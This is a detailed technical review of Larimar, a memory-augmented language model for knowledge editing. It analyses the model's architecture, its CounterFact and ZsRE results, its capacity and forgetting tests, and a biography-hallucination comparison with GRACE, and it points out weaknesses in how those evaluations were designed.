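Forgetting a fact also requires the original text, because Larimar has to recompute the text's encoding and weights. The reference memory must therefore stay fixed, or the same text would get different weights later. Forgetting is simpler in GRACE, where an engineer can delete an entry from a list.

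### From the readout to the decoder

The readout has 768 numbers, but GPT-J's activations have 4,096, and its 28 layers all work differently. Larimar connects the two with a technique from *Optimus* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft model that joined a small BERT to a small GPT-2. Larimar multiplies the readout by a learned matrix, W_M, and cuts the resulting long vector into one piece for each decoder layer. It puts each piece in that layer's key-value cache, as if it came from a token before the prompt.

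Each layer then attends to the memory as it does to any earlier token. The attention weights add up to 1, so the more weight the prompt gets, the less the memory gets. If the memory gets little weight, the decoder mostly continues the prompt as it would have without the memory.

Li and colleagues compared the cache with a simpler method that adds the vector to each token's embedding, the token's representation before the first layer. The cache worked significantly better, and using both worked slightly better still. They suggest that the cache works better because every layer can access the vector directly. By comparison, GRACE's replacement vector reaches only the layers after the edited one.

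Kollias and colleagues write that the readout expands into key-value pairs, but the size of Larimar-1.3B suggests that the key and the value are the same vector. Its decoder has 810,406,400 parameters, about 36.4 million more than GPT2-large. GPT2-large has 36 layers and activations of 1,280 numbers, so a matrix that produces one vector per layer from 768 numbers needs 35.4 million parameters. Separate keys and values would need twice as many. The matrix for Li and colleagues' embedding route would account for most of the remaining million or so parameters, so Larimar-1.3B probably uses both routes, as Li and colleagues' model does by default.

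### One vector in place of a sentence

The obvious alternative to Larimar is to put the corrected sentence in the prompt. A 23-token sentence, the average length in the GPT-3 biographies, adds 23 keys and 23 values to the cache in each layer, or 5.3 million numbers in total for GPT-J. Everything Larimar adds to the cache comes from the 768 numbers of the readout. These counts exaggerate the difference in information, since the 23 tokens determine all 5.3 million numbers. More importantly, the prompt keeps every word separate. After writing "was born in", the decoder can attend to the token for "Romsey" and copy it, whereas Larimar's decoder has to reconstruct the name from a vector that represents the whole sentence.

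Compressing the facts into memory adds only one position to the cache, however many facts are stored, whereas a prompt gets longer with every sentence added. It also removes the need to choose which sentences to include, although retrieving the right facts then depends on accurate addressing weights.

Larimar is most likely to lose details that can't be predicted from the rest of the sentence. In *Needle in the Haystack for Memory Based Large Language Models*, Nelson, Kollias and colleagues (2024) hid a number in a long text and asked Larimar for it. Recall fell when the number had more digits. They attribute this to the difficulty of reconstructing the number from its encoding, because finding the right encoding had not become harder. Dates and unusual names in biographies are similarly hard to guess. Kuratov and colleagues used vectors to store up to 160 tokens, but they optimized each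 vector for its own text. Their result doesn't show that Larimar can do as well, because its encoder processes each text in a single pass.

Larimar can also lose links between texts because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, it encodes each segment separately and keeps no record of their order. The encoding of "He was educated at University College" doesn't identify the person unless the encoded text also names him. If two sentences give different addresses for the same man, the memory doesn't record which came later.

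*Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* (2025) introduces MemReasoner, which adds information about order and repeated reads to this kind of memory, and compares it with a fine-tuned Larimar-1.3B. On short stories about people moving around, Larimar scored 63 on questions that depend on one fact and 42 on questions that depend on two, even without any irrelevant text. Fine-tuning evidently did not make up for the lack of order information and repeated reads.

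### Training

The encoder, the memory and the decoder learn together. Training samples a group of texts X, called an episode, writes it to the memory, and reads it back. Leaving out the averages, it maximizes

ln p(X | W, M) + a ln p(X | e(X)) − b KL(q(W) ‖ p(W)) + ln p(pretraining text),

where e(X) stands for the encodings and a and b set the importance of two of the terms.

The first term rewards the decoder for reproducing the texts from the readouts. This trains the decoder to use the memory and the encoder to produce vectors that can still be recovered after being stored together. The second term skips the memory and sends each encoding to the decoder, so that the encoding contains enough information to rebuild its text.

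The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the KL term penalizes reading weights that stray from a standard bell curve. Pham and colleagues wanted this so that they could draw random weights and generate new images in the style of the stored ones. Editing facts doesn't require inventing new ones, and the term seems to have done harm. Das and colleagues trained two versions of Larimar-6B that differed only in this term. The version with it succeeded on 69.8% of single edits, and the version without it on 99.6%. They left the term out of the version they used for their main results.

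The last term is ordinary next-token prediction, which keeps the decoder from losing its general ability while it learns to use the memory. Das and colleagues report perplexities of 14.6 for Larimar-1.3B and 15.9 for Larimar-6B on 1,000 samples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. These figures are weak evidence for their conclusion that the memory barely affects the decoder, because the paper omits the perplexities of GPT2-large and GPT-J on the same samples, and the training text also came from WikiText.

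Larimar's training data had 7.6 million examples, each a chunk of 64 tokens. A typical biography sentence and its correction would fit in one chunk, but a paragraph would not. Das and colleagues call the restriction to short facts an obvious limitation of the current design. Training on Wikipedia may help Larimar write biographies in Wikipedia's style, whatever its memory contains.

During training, the model queries the memory with the text it has just written there, but in use the query is only a prompt, and the memory has to supply the missing part. The decoder therefore learns from readouts that closely match complete texts and may later receive readouts that don't.

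The standard memory matrix has 512 rows of 768 numbers. A plain list of 512 encodings would take up as much space, so the matrix saves space only when it holds more facts than it has rows, and exact recall is then impossible. An engineer can change the number of rows without retraining, and Das and colleagues used 1,000 rows for 1,000 sequential edits.

### Deciding when to use the memory

Larimar returns a readout for every query, so it needs a separate way to detect prompts unrelated to the stored facts. Das and colleagues tried two scope detectors for this.

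The external detector uses MiniLM, a separate sentence encoder trained on 1.1 billion pairs of sentences. It stores a vector of 384 numbers for each fact and measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector and the nearest stored one. On 3,800 test examples its equal error rate was 2.9%, meaning that at a suitable threshold it wrongly accepted 2.9% of the unrelated prompts and wrongly rejected the same share of the related ones. The internal detector is a classifier that uses Larimar's own encodings. Das and colleagues trained it on CounterFact, a set of false statements for testing editors, with rephrasings as positive examples and facts about similar subjects as negative ones. It protected unrelated answers much less well than the external detector, even though they also tested it on CounterFact.

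The external detector's list grows by one vector with every fact, like GRACE's codebook, and Larimar has to search it for every prompt. The memory matrix was supposed to avoid this. Each entry is small and the search is fast, but with this detector the complete system no longer has a fixed size. It also depends on a list of separate entries to decide whether the shared memory has any influence.

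## Larimar on short facts: accuracy, capacity and scope

Das and colleagues tested Larimar in 2024 on facts whose answers are a few words long, such as a city or a profession. Their main test set, CounterFact, comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced ROME. In each of its 21,919 records, the editing method must replace a true fact with a false one. For example, one record printed in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) moves the workplace of the soprano Selma Kurz from Vienna to London. The new facts are deliberately false so that the model is unlikely to favour them before the edit. A high score therefore means that the decoder follows the edit, even though its answer is factually wrong.

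### Choosing between two answers

Edit success on CounterFact is the share of edited prompts for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. After "Selma Kurz was employed in", for example, the new answer, "London", must be more probable than the old one, "Vienna". The paraphrase score is the same measure for rephrased prompts, such as "Selma Kurz took up work in". The neighbourhood score uses prompts about other subjects that share the old answer, such as "Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked in the city of", where "Vienna" should still be more probable than "London".

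Das and colleagues made single edits from the first 2,000 records. They took the figures for the other editors from earlier papers, including *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced IKE. All the rows below use GPT-J.

| Editor | Edit success | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
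| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| New fact placed in the prompt | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| IKE, with 32 demonstrations | 100.0 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| Larimar-6B | 99.6 | 88.4 | 80.4 |
| Larimar-6B, with up to two rephrasings also stored | 99.8 | 93.6 | 79.2 |
| Larimar-6B without its scope detector | 99.6 | 93.6 | 13.7 |

Larimar's weakness is rephrased prompts, on which it scores more than ten points below ROME. IKE also outscores Larimar on these prompts, but it takes its demonstrations from other CounterFact records, and its score falls to 73.8 without the demonstrations that show paraphrases.

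None of these scores measures what the model writes. Suppose that after an edit, a model gives the new answer, "London", a probability of 3%, the original answer, "Vienna", 2%, and "Paris" 40%. The edit counts as a success, although the model would probably write "Paris". Larimar's margin in favour of the new answer is usually much larger, averaging 96 percentage points on edited prompts and 55 on rephrased ones. But on neighbourhood prompts the true answer leads by only 4 points on average, and by 7 in the unedited GPT-J, so the model might often write neither answer. CounterFact also has prompts for generating longer text, with scores for fluency and for consistency with the new fact, but Das and colleagues do not report these scores for Larimar.

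Newer editors are still less reliable on rephrased prompts when the model has to generate the answer. *KLOD* (2026) describes a free-generation test on 500 CounterFact cases after 3,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With the best editors, the model produced the exact new answer for over 99% of edited prompts but only 48% to 62% of rephrased ones.

Scoring is stricter on ZsRE than on CounterFact, because the right answer has to be the model's most probable answer. Larimar-6B scored 94.5 on edited questions and 70.4 on rephrased ones, while ROME with GPT-J scored 99.8 and 95.9. Larimar therefore trailed by 25.5 points on rephrased questions, which Das and colleagues describe as "slightly lower" generalization. Storing two rephrasings reduced the gap to 14 points.

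### How an irrelevant readout causes errors

Without the scope detector, Larimar-6B's neighbourhood score falls from 80.4 to 13.7, while its paraphrase score rises from 88.4 to 93.6. The detector therefore protects unrelated answers at the cost of wrongly rejecting some rephrasings. (The paper's main text has this trade-off the wrong way round.)

The fall occurs because Larimar's memory, when it holds one fact, returns a multiple of that fact's encoding for every query. The decoder therefore receives a prompt about Leibniz together with a vector that represents Selma Kurz working in London, and it favours "London". Without the memory, Larimar favours the true answer on 83.6% of neighbourhood prompts, so the irrelevant readout makes about 70 answers in every 100 wrong. Checking the stored facts more carefully would not prevent this, because "London" would be the wrong answer for Leibniz even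 if Kurz really had worked there.

Larimar's training probably contributes to the problem. During training, the readouts came from the same text that the decoder had to write, so the decoder was never trained to ignore a readout.

An irrelevant sentence in the prompt has a similar effect. When Zheng and colleagues put only the new fact in the prompt, the neighbourhood score was 37.9 with GPT-J and 32.3 with OPT-175B, a model almost 30 times larger. IKE's demonstrations raised these scores to 77.0 and 85.1. Some of the demonstrations show a new fact followed by an unrelated question whose answer stays the same. Without those demonstrations, GPT-J scored 11.5. A decoder can therefore learn from examples to ignore an irrelevant fact, at least when the fact is given as text.

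Larimar's good neighbourhood score depends on the external detector. With the internal detector, the score was 15.7 after four rounds of training and 45.7 after eight. The four-round score was the same as with no detector in that configuration, so the internal detector was apparently accepting almost every prompt.

### A thousand edits in sequence

Das and colleagues also repeated GRACE's sequential test on ZsRE. After all 1,000 edits, they asked every question again and measured the F1 of the answers. Larimar-1.3B scored 0.97, Larimar-6B 0.92 and GRACE 0.93. These differences are too small to rank the methods, especially because GRACE edited T5, a far smaller model.

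The test also made it easy for Larimar to retain edits. With 1,000 rows and a reference memory built in advance from the 1,000 prompts, each prompt could have its own row. Early edits would then survive because later ones would be stored in different places, as in GRACE's codebook. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Larimar retains edits that have to share rows.

To see how Larimar handled rephrasings, Das and colleagues wrote some phrasings of each fact to memory and tested the model on the others over 3,000 edits. They used one set of 1,000 facts with ten phrasings each and another of 511 facts with about twenty. Larimar's F1 score began near zero and passed GRACE's at around 600 edits. Das and colleagues attribute GRACE's early lead to training on the edit set, but a likelier reason is that T5 could already answer some of the questions before editing. Larimar also had an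 advantage, because its reference memory again held a prompt for every fact from the start, while GRACE had to build its codebook as the edits arrived.

A smaller experiment with Larimar-1.3B suggests why rephrasings fail. Das and colleagues stored one to ten phrasings of each fact, asked for the facts in phrasings they had not stored, and compared the two ways of computing addressing weights.

| Facts stored | Phrasings stored per fact | Recall with the pseudo-inverse | Recall with the nearest-row rule |
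|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

With one phrasing per fact and the nearest-row rule, recall was no better with one stored fact than with 200. A memory holding a single fact cannot return the wrong one, and under this rule it should return the encoding at full length. The decoder therefore seems to have received the right encoding. It still missed the answer about a third of the time, apparently because the prompt was worded differently from the stored text, and better retrieval would not correct those failures.

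### Editing speed

Larimar's clearest advantage is speed. On one A100 processor, an edit took 1.1 seconds with a GPT-2 decoder and 1.7 seconds with GPT-J. ROME took 4.8 and 13.9 seconds respectively, and GRACE took 13.9 and 19.3. Das and colleagues summarize this as a speed-up of 8 to 10 times, though the individual ratios range from about 4 to 13. However, Larimar needs substantial training before the first edit because its encoder, memory and decoder must be trained together, whereas GRACE can be added to an ordinary pretrained model.

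The timings also suggest that GRACE's published 0.13 seconds per edit on GPT2-XL covers only one gradient step, since 100 steps at that rate would take 13 seconds, close to the 13.9 measured here.

### More facts than rows

To measure capacity, Das and colleagues wrote CounterFact edits to the memory in a single batch. With 512 rows of memory, edit success stayed near 100% up to 512 facts and fell to 82% at 1,024. In smaller memories, success was around 80% with two facts per row and 54% with four.

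The write equation explains the decline. If W holds the addressing weights of N facts and Z their encodings, reading all the facts back gives

WM = WW⁺Z.

The matrix WW⁺ gives the share of each encoding that goes into each readout. Its diagonal entries are the shares of each fact's encoding that go into that fact's own readout. If the memory has K rows, there are N ≥ K facts and W has rank K, the diagonal adds up to K, so the average diagonal entry is h = K/N. In each row of WW⁺, the squared entries add up to that row's diagonal entry. If the encodings have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the other facts therefore contribute a vector of length about √(h − h²) to a typical readout.

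| Facts per row | Share of the fact's own encoding | Length of the contribution from other facts | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 80% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | about 54% |

At two facts per row, the interference is as strong as the signal. Real encodings are related to one another, so these lengths are only a rough guide. But they show that overfilling the memory degrades many facts at once, whereas a full list could keep its existing entries intact if no new ones were added.

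Adding rows to the memory raises its capacity, but edit success fell slightly, to 94%, when Das and colleagues used more than 512 rows and filled them all. They suggest this is because Larimar was trained with 512. More rows also make writing slower. Nelson and colleagues report that the computation needed for the pseudo-inverse is proportional to K³, where K is the number of rows, so doubling the rows requires about eight times as much computation for that step.

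Some weight editors have scaled much further. ROME begins to degrade at 32 edits, but *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) tests MEMIT on up to 10,000 facts and finds that it performs best of the four editors compared when the number of edits is large. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance up to two million edits without an external memory.

### Forgetting one fact

In the forgetting test, Das and colleagues wrote N facts to a memory with 512 rows, removed one and wrote "unknown" in its place. They then measured recall of the removed fact and of the others.

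| Test set and number of facts | Removed fact, 1.3B model | Retained facts, 1.3B model | Removed fact, 6B model | Retained facts, 6B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, N = K (512) | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.0 | 0.993 |
| CounterFact, N = 2K (1,024) | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| ZsRE, N = K (512) | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| ZsRE, N = 2K (1,024) | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Removal worked in every case, but at N = 2K the model also lost between a fifth and a half of the facts it was meant to keep. The removal is unlikely to be the main cause of this loss, since taking out one fact of 1,024 barely changes the interference among the rest. The memory already held twice as many facts as rows, and the capacity test found a similar loss on CounterFact without removing anything.

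For comparison, the Larimar paper tested Llama 2 13B with 20 facts in the prompt, half of them marked as unknown. The model still recalled 75% of the marked CounterFact facts, about the same rate as for the unmarked ones.

The near-zero recall of removed facts applies to the original prompts. In another test, Das and colleagues took about 300 facts that the decoder already knew, wrote "unknown" to the memory for each, and tried to extract the answer from 20 outputs to rephrased prompts. They succeeded for 17.6% of facts with Larimar, compared with 29.0% after deletion with ROME and 49.3% with MEMIT. With Larimar, the old fact is still in the decoder's weights and can reappear when the memory fails to suppress it.

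### From a short answer to a biography

Das and colleagues note that Larimar is restricted to short facts and that its training covers only sentence completion. Both limits matter for generating biographies, which requires reproducing many details over several sentences.

CounterFact requires far less detail than the biographies. It has only 749 different answers, about 60 for each type of relation. If the prompt establishes that the answer is a city of employment, for example, choosing among 60 candidates takes about 6 bits of information. A 23-token replacement sentence in the biographies contains about 160 bits, by the estimate used earlier for GRACE. An imprecise readout may be enough to pick out London but not an unusual surname or an exact date. Errors also accumulate in longer text. A decoder that got each token right 97% of the time, independently, would write a 23-token sentence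 correctly only about half the time.

Short-answer tests can also miss what the model writes after the answer. In the sequential experiments, Das and colleagues stored a full stop after each answer to discourage Larimar from continuing. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did not test Larimar, but they let other edited models continue until they stopped naturally. GRACE's reliability on CounterFact with Llama 2 fell from 0.998 to 0.013, mainly because the model added false information after the right answer.

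The closest comparison with biographies comes from *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, in which Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) had edited models write articles about the subject of an edit and a related subject. They rated the articles with a classifier, which they checked against human ratings, although the human raters agreed only weakly with one another. Short-answer scores had almost no correlation with whether the articles kept other facts correct (−0.08 to 0.05) and only a weak correlation with whether they reflected the edit (0.10 to 0.17). ROME had an edit success of 99.9 on GPT-J but averaged 2.8 out of 7 for reflecting the edit in articles about the edit's subject.

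The study did not test Larimar, but one of its examples shows how an edit can succeed even when the resulting biography is false. After MEMIT was used to change the birthplace of the writer Paul Guimard to Russia, the model wrote about a Russian cosplayer of the same name, born in the 1980s.

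## The biography experiment: Larimar against GRACE

Later in 2024, three of Larimar's creators compared it with GRACE on longer text. Kollias and colleagues presented the results at an ICML workshop on language models and cognition. Because psychology relates hallucination to memory, they tested whether a language model with an explicit memory would hallucinate less. Larimar did worse than GRACE in the first run, and did better only after they multiplied every memory readout by a constant.

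### One sentence at a time

The experiment uses the 238 biographies that GPT-3 wrote for Manakul and colleagues, together with the true Wikipedia entries. Kollias and colleagues split both texts into sentences and paired each GPT-3 sentence (the "prompt") with the next sentence of the Wikipedia entry (the "input"). For John Russell Reynolds, for example, the first prompt is GPT-3's false statement that he was a lawyer, judge and author, and the input is Wikipedia's second sentence, which gives his birthplace as Romsey.

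Each pair goes through three steps:

1. The program informs the model of the pair. Larimar writes it to memory, while GRACE makes an edit that links the prompt to the input.
2. The program gives the model the prompt alone. Larimar encodes the prompt, gets a readout and continues the prompt with the readout in its key-value cache. The edited GRACE model simply continues the prompt.
3. The program adds the new sentence to the biography and moves on to the next pair.

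The finished biography opens with GPT-3's first sentence, which neither system has a chance to correct. For Reynolds, that sentence gives the wrong dates and profession.

This test is harder than the one in which GRACE had a perplexity of 7.14, because the model has to write each sentence itself. But a mistake can't spread beyond its own sentence, because the next prompt is always GPT-3's next sentence, not the one the model just wrote. The task is therefore between teacher forcing and free generation. The prompts are also shorter than in the earlier test, where Hartvigsen and colleagues supplied all of GPT-3's text up to the error.

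Both systems seem to have held only one correction at a time. Kollias and colleagues mention reinitializing the GRACE model for each pair. Larimar's readouts pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the encodings it wrote, as the read equations predict for a memory holding a single text. The experiment therefore tests whether a system can reproduce a stored sentence, but not whether it can find the right one among many.

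The experiment used the 1.3B version of Larimar, which has 335 million parameters in its encoder and 810 million in its decoder, or 1.15 billion together. For GRACE, it used the GPT2-XL model that Hartvigsen and colleagues had fine-tuned, which has 1.56 billion parameters, and kept their settings for the edited layer.

### Memory alone did worse

Kollias and colleagues compared each finished biography with the Wikipedia entry and averaged the scores over all 238 subjects.

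| System | ROUGE-L | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.49 ± 0.18 | 0.44 ± 0.17 |
| Larimar | 0.39 ± 0.14 | 0.33 ± 0.13 |
| Larimar, with the written encoding in place of the readout | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.72 ± 0.15 |

Even with an added memory, Larimar scored lower than GRACE, by 0.10 on ROUGE-L and 0.11 on Jaccard, although it had just stored the sentence it was supposed to write. If the figures after the ± sign are standard deviations across biographies, the averages are accurate to about 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

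The experiment also can't show how much either system gained from its correction, because Kollias and colleagues did not run the models without one or score GPT-3's original biographies. Any two biographies of the same man share his name and phrases such as "he was", so some of the 0.39 score does not depend on the memory.

The last row of the table shows what the paper calls the ideal case, in which the decoder skips the memory and directly receives the encoding that Larimar had written, which represents the prompt and the input together. The scores roughly doubled, so the encoding contained most of the missing sentence and the decoder could write it out. Larimar was therefore losing the information, or at least the use of it, between the write and the read.

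Even in the ideal case, ROUGE-L was 0.79 rather than 1. Part of the gap comes from the uncorrected opening sentence, which would limit the Reynolds biography to about 0.93 even if every later sentence were perfect. The rest presumably comes from details that the decoder could not rebuild from 768 numbers.

In another variation, Kollias and colleagues added some of the correct sentence's tokens to the prompt. Jaccard similarity rose from 0.33 with none of them to 0.43 with a quarter, 0.60 with half and 0.69 with three quarters. They describe this as hallucination falling as the model gets more of the input, but the result is weak evidence about the memory. They do not say whether the program counts the supplied tokens as output. If it does, a system that only repeated those tokens would score about 0.75 when given three quarters of a sentence.

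### Multiplying the readout by a constant

The readouts had the right direction but were only a third to a quarter as long as the written encodings. Kollias and colleagues therefore scaled up the readouts before passing them to the decoder, using the same factor for every sentence of every biography. This required no training.

| Scaling factor | Average ROUGE-L | Difference from GRACE | Deviation (±) |
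|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.39 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.62 | +0.13 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.71 | +0.22 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.72 | +0.23 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.69 | +0.20 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.64 | +0.15 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.59 | +0.10 | 1.12 |

The best score, 0.72, is 47% higher than GRACE's 0.49 and 0.07 below the ideal case. Kollias and colleagues attribute the 0.07 gap to using one factor for all texts, since each readout would need a slightly different factor to match its encoding exactly. They show the Jaccard scores only in a chart, where the peak is also around 3 and 4.

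The standard deviation of 1.12 at factor 7 must be a misprint. ROUGE-L ranges from 0 to 1, so with an average of 0.59 the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.59 × 0.41), or about 0.49. The intended figure is probably 0.12. The anonymous version that Kollias and colleagues submitted to the workshop also has 1.12.

### John Russell Reynolds, sentence by sentence

Kollias and colleagues print one biography in full, that of Reynolds. The outputs pair up with the sentences in the Wikipedia entry if we assume that the program split a sentence at the full stop in "M.B.", which gives eight pairs. In the table, "correct" means that the output matches the Wikipedia sentence except for small changes in wording.

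| Wikipedia | Larimar | Larimar, factor 4 | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Romsey, Hampshire, to the minister John Reynolds; grandson of Dr. Henry Revell Reynolds | Lawyer, judge and author; member of the Royal Society; Lord Chancellor | Correct, except that he is born "as John Reynolds" | Born in Romsey, Hampshire; educated at Repton, Romsey and Cambridge; called to the bar |
| Taught by his father, then at University College, London; three gold medals | Born in London to a barrister; Eton and Cambridge; member of the Cambridge Apostles | Taught by his father; educated "in Parliament"; three gold medals | Called to the bar in 1989; Queen's Counsel in 1991 |
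| Graduated M.B. in 1851 | Correct | Queen's Counsel in 1859 | Correct |
| At the University of London; scholarship and gold medal in medicine | Correct | Correct | Advocate for the rights of women and children |
| M.D. in 1852; began practice in Leeds | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Moved to London, to a house at 38 Grosvenor Street where Dr. Marshall Hall had lived | Books on slander, copyright and patents | Moved to London and "took a room"; a "Dr Grosvenor" appears | Books on copyright and patents |
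| Hall told his patients that Reynolds had succeeded him | Hall looked back on Cambridge in a series of lectures | Correct | Hall announced his retirement; born in Dublin |
| This broke with custom, and the College of Physicians censured Hall | Books on Shakespeare | Correct | Books on Shakespeare |

With a scaling factor of 4, Larimar got four sentences right and a fifth nearly right. Without scaling it got three right, and GRACE got two. But unscaled Larimar's average over the 238 biographies was lower than GRACE's, so Reynolds may not be a typical case.

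The unscaled version repeated many of GPT-3's false statements, including that Reynolds was born in London, went to Eton and Cambridge, and wrote about law and Shakespeare. The decoder also added new false statements, such as that he was Lord Chancellor from 1832 to 1836, a term that would have begun when he was about four. The Wikipedia entry neither supports nor rules out the claim that he was a member of the Royal Society.

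Scaling removed nearly all of GPT-3's false statements. Apart from the opening sentence, the only one left is that Reynolds became a Queen's Counsel in 1859. But the scaled version replaced a true statement from the unscaled one, that he received his M.B. in 1851.

The scaled version also contains new false statements. In it, Reynolds was "educated at his father's profession in Parliament", the house is a room, and Grosvenor Street is a doctor. Most of these mistakes use the right details but relate them wrongly. Dr. Marshall Hall, Grosvenor and "had lived" all come from the Wikipedia sentence. "As John Reynolds" is a similar mistake, since that was his father's name. The vector apparently preserved most of the words in these sentences but not the relations between them.

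GRACE's errors look different. Its first sentence correctly begins with Romsey but then returns to Cambridge and the law. Another correctly begins "Hall announced" but continues with "his retirement". In both cases, the stored value affected only the first few words. The two sentences that GRACE got right are short (5 and 13 words). Four others contain nothing specific from the correction, although their prompts were identical to those used for the edits and should have matched the stored keys. The learned values may have been too weak to change even the first words, but a failed lookup would have the same result.

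### How the program seems to have cut the outputs

Several GRACE sentences stop mid-phrase. One ends "called to the Bar in 18" and another with an opening bracket. All eight outputs are within one word of the length of the Wikipedia sentence they should have matched. The program therefore seems to have cut each output to the length of the right answer, a step that Kollias and colleagues do not describe.

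The cut probably helped GRACE, though it looks unfair. In the six sentences GRACE got wrong, its output had departed from the Wikipedia text well before the cut, so a longer output would mainly have added more wrong words. Yang and colleagues often saw GRACE keep generating after a correct answer, so the cut may also be why the two correct sentences end cleanly, and in ordinary use nobody would know where to make it.

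Larimar's outputs have matching lengths too. The Wikipedia sentence about Reynolds's education has 31 words and punctuation marks in total, and so do both of Larimar's versions. But Larimar's outputs seem to have been cut at the beginning rather than the end. Some of its sentences begin with the end of GPT-3's prompt, such as "an English lawyer, judge, and author" or the last few titles in a list of law books. The second scaled sentence lacks its first two words, "He received".

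The program could have produced all of this by joining the prompt and Larimar's continuation, then keeping only as many tokens from the end as the Wikipedia sentence has. A continuation longer than that sentence would lose its first words, and the end of the prompt would fill the space left by a shorter one. On this reading, the scaled decoder wrote nothing when it should have written "In 1851, he graduated M.B.", and the last nine tokens of the prompt, about the Queen's Counsel, filled the space. The unscaled decoder would likewise have written nothing in place of the sentences about Grosvenor Street and the College of Physicians.

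This is an inference from one printed example. The decoder might instead have repeated parts of its prompts, though starting mid-sentence would be odd. If the inference is right, GPT-3 wrote some of the remaining falsehoods, not Larimar. They would have lowered Larimar's scores, most of all without scaling. Part of the improvement from 0.39 to 0.72 would then come from the decoder writing a sentence where it had previously stopped immediately.

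### Weighing the comparison

A high overlap score does not mean that the text is true. The scaled sentence about Reynolds's education has 26 words, 20 of which appear in the same order in the 27-word Wikipedia sentence. Its ROUGE-L is therefore 0.75, above the average of 0.72, even though it says Reynolds went to Parliament instead of University College. Scaling almost certainly reduced factual errors, but overlap scores alone don't show by how much. The reference texts are Wikipedia entries, and a system can hardly go from 0.39 to 0.72 without reproducing many more of their statements. The Reynolds biography also contains fewer false statements after scaling.

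The two systems also differ in ways unrelated to memory. To compute Jaccard similarity, Kollias and colleagues split Larimar's texts with its encoder's tokenizer and GRACE's texts with the GPT-2 tokenizer. The same pair of texts can score differently under the two tokenizers, because GPT-2's treats a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word without one. This can't explain the main result, since the systems rank in the same order on ROUGE-L, by a similar margin.

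The difference between the decoders is harder to dismiss. Larimar was trained on Wikipedia articles, whereas the model used with GRACE had been fine-tuned on GPT-3's accurate sentences, mixed with some web text. Larimar was therefore trained on more text in the style of the references. Some of the 238 entries may even have been in its training data, and Kollias and colleagues report no check for this. These advantages were the same at every scaling factor, so Larimar's rise from 0.39 to 0.72 is still good evidence that scaling works. Its lead over GRACE is weaker evidence that Larimar is the better design.

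Kollias and colleagues chose the best factor using the same 238 biographies on which they report its score. This would normally make the result look better than it is, but the effect here should be tiny because they adjusted one number, tried seven values and averaged over many biographies. Every factor from 2 to 7 beats GRACE, and the range of 3 to 4 also follows from the lengths of the vectors, which they could measure without scoring any output. A factor chosen on half of the biographies would probably have done about as well on the other half. The experiment does not test whether the chosen factor would suit other kinds of text.

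A bigger problem is that only Larimar was adjusted for this task. GRACE kept its settings from the earlier experiment, including 100 gradient steps per edit, which had left perplexity at 7.14. MELO had already reached 1.04 on the original version of the task. Training GRACE for more steps, or comparing Larimar with MELO instead, might have narrowed the gap. Still, Kollias and colleagues followed normal practice in using a competitor's published settings, and scaling takes far less computation than extra training would.

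Both systems receive the correct next sentence before writing it. A program that stored the Wikipedia sentences as plain text and printed them on request would score about 0.93 on the Reynolds biography, better than Larimar's average even in the ideal case. Supplying the sentences is fair, because every editing method needs someone to provide the correction, and GRACE received the same ones. But the scores only measure how faithfully the systems recall stored sentences, so a result of 0.72 gives no reason to expect fewer false statements about a person whose biography nobody has stored.

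Larimar's memory also contains the falsehoods. A diagram by Kollias and colleagues shows that the program joins the prompt and the input into one text before encoding it. The encoding for the first pair therefore represents both that Reynolds was a lawyer and that he was born in Romsey, and a decoder that followed the memory perfectly could write either. The prompt is stored because Larimar later uses it to query the memory, and storing it makes the two encodings more alike. GRACE similarly takes its key from the false sentence. But with only one text in memory, there is nothing else to retrieve, so Larimar might have done as well with the Wikipedia sentence alone. Kollias and colleagues did not test this.

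Holding one pair at a time favours Larimar, because a single biography sentence has nothing to interfere with it. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe interference between items as the defining characteristic of memories that spread information over shared parameters. Larimar's matrix shares its rows in a similar way, and its recall of short facts fell once it held more facts than rows. The test also doesn't measure what GRACE does best, which is keeping more than a thousand edits without losing the early ones. The result therefore can't be carried over to a memory that holds all 238 biographies, though Kollias and colleagues could reasonably answer that a system has to reproduce one sentence before it can manage a thousand, and that testing this separately shows where Larimar fails.

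### Running time

Larimar took 3.1 seconds on average to produce a biography. GRACE took 162.5 seconds, or 37.8 without the time spent reinitializing the model for each pair. Larimar was 52 times faster by the first figure and 12 times faster by the second.

The smaller ratio, 12, is more useful because it excludes reinitialization. Reinitialization takes more than three quarters of GRACE's time in the experiment, but someone who wanted to keep the edits would not do it. This ratio also agrees well with the times Das and colleagues reported for single edits with GPT-2 decoders.

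Most of the remaining difference probably comes from GRACE's gradient steps. Scaling Larimar's readout adds one multiplication per number, which takes almost no time. The comparison leaves out the time spent training Larimar beforehand, and Kollias and colleagues do not name the hardware they used.

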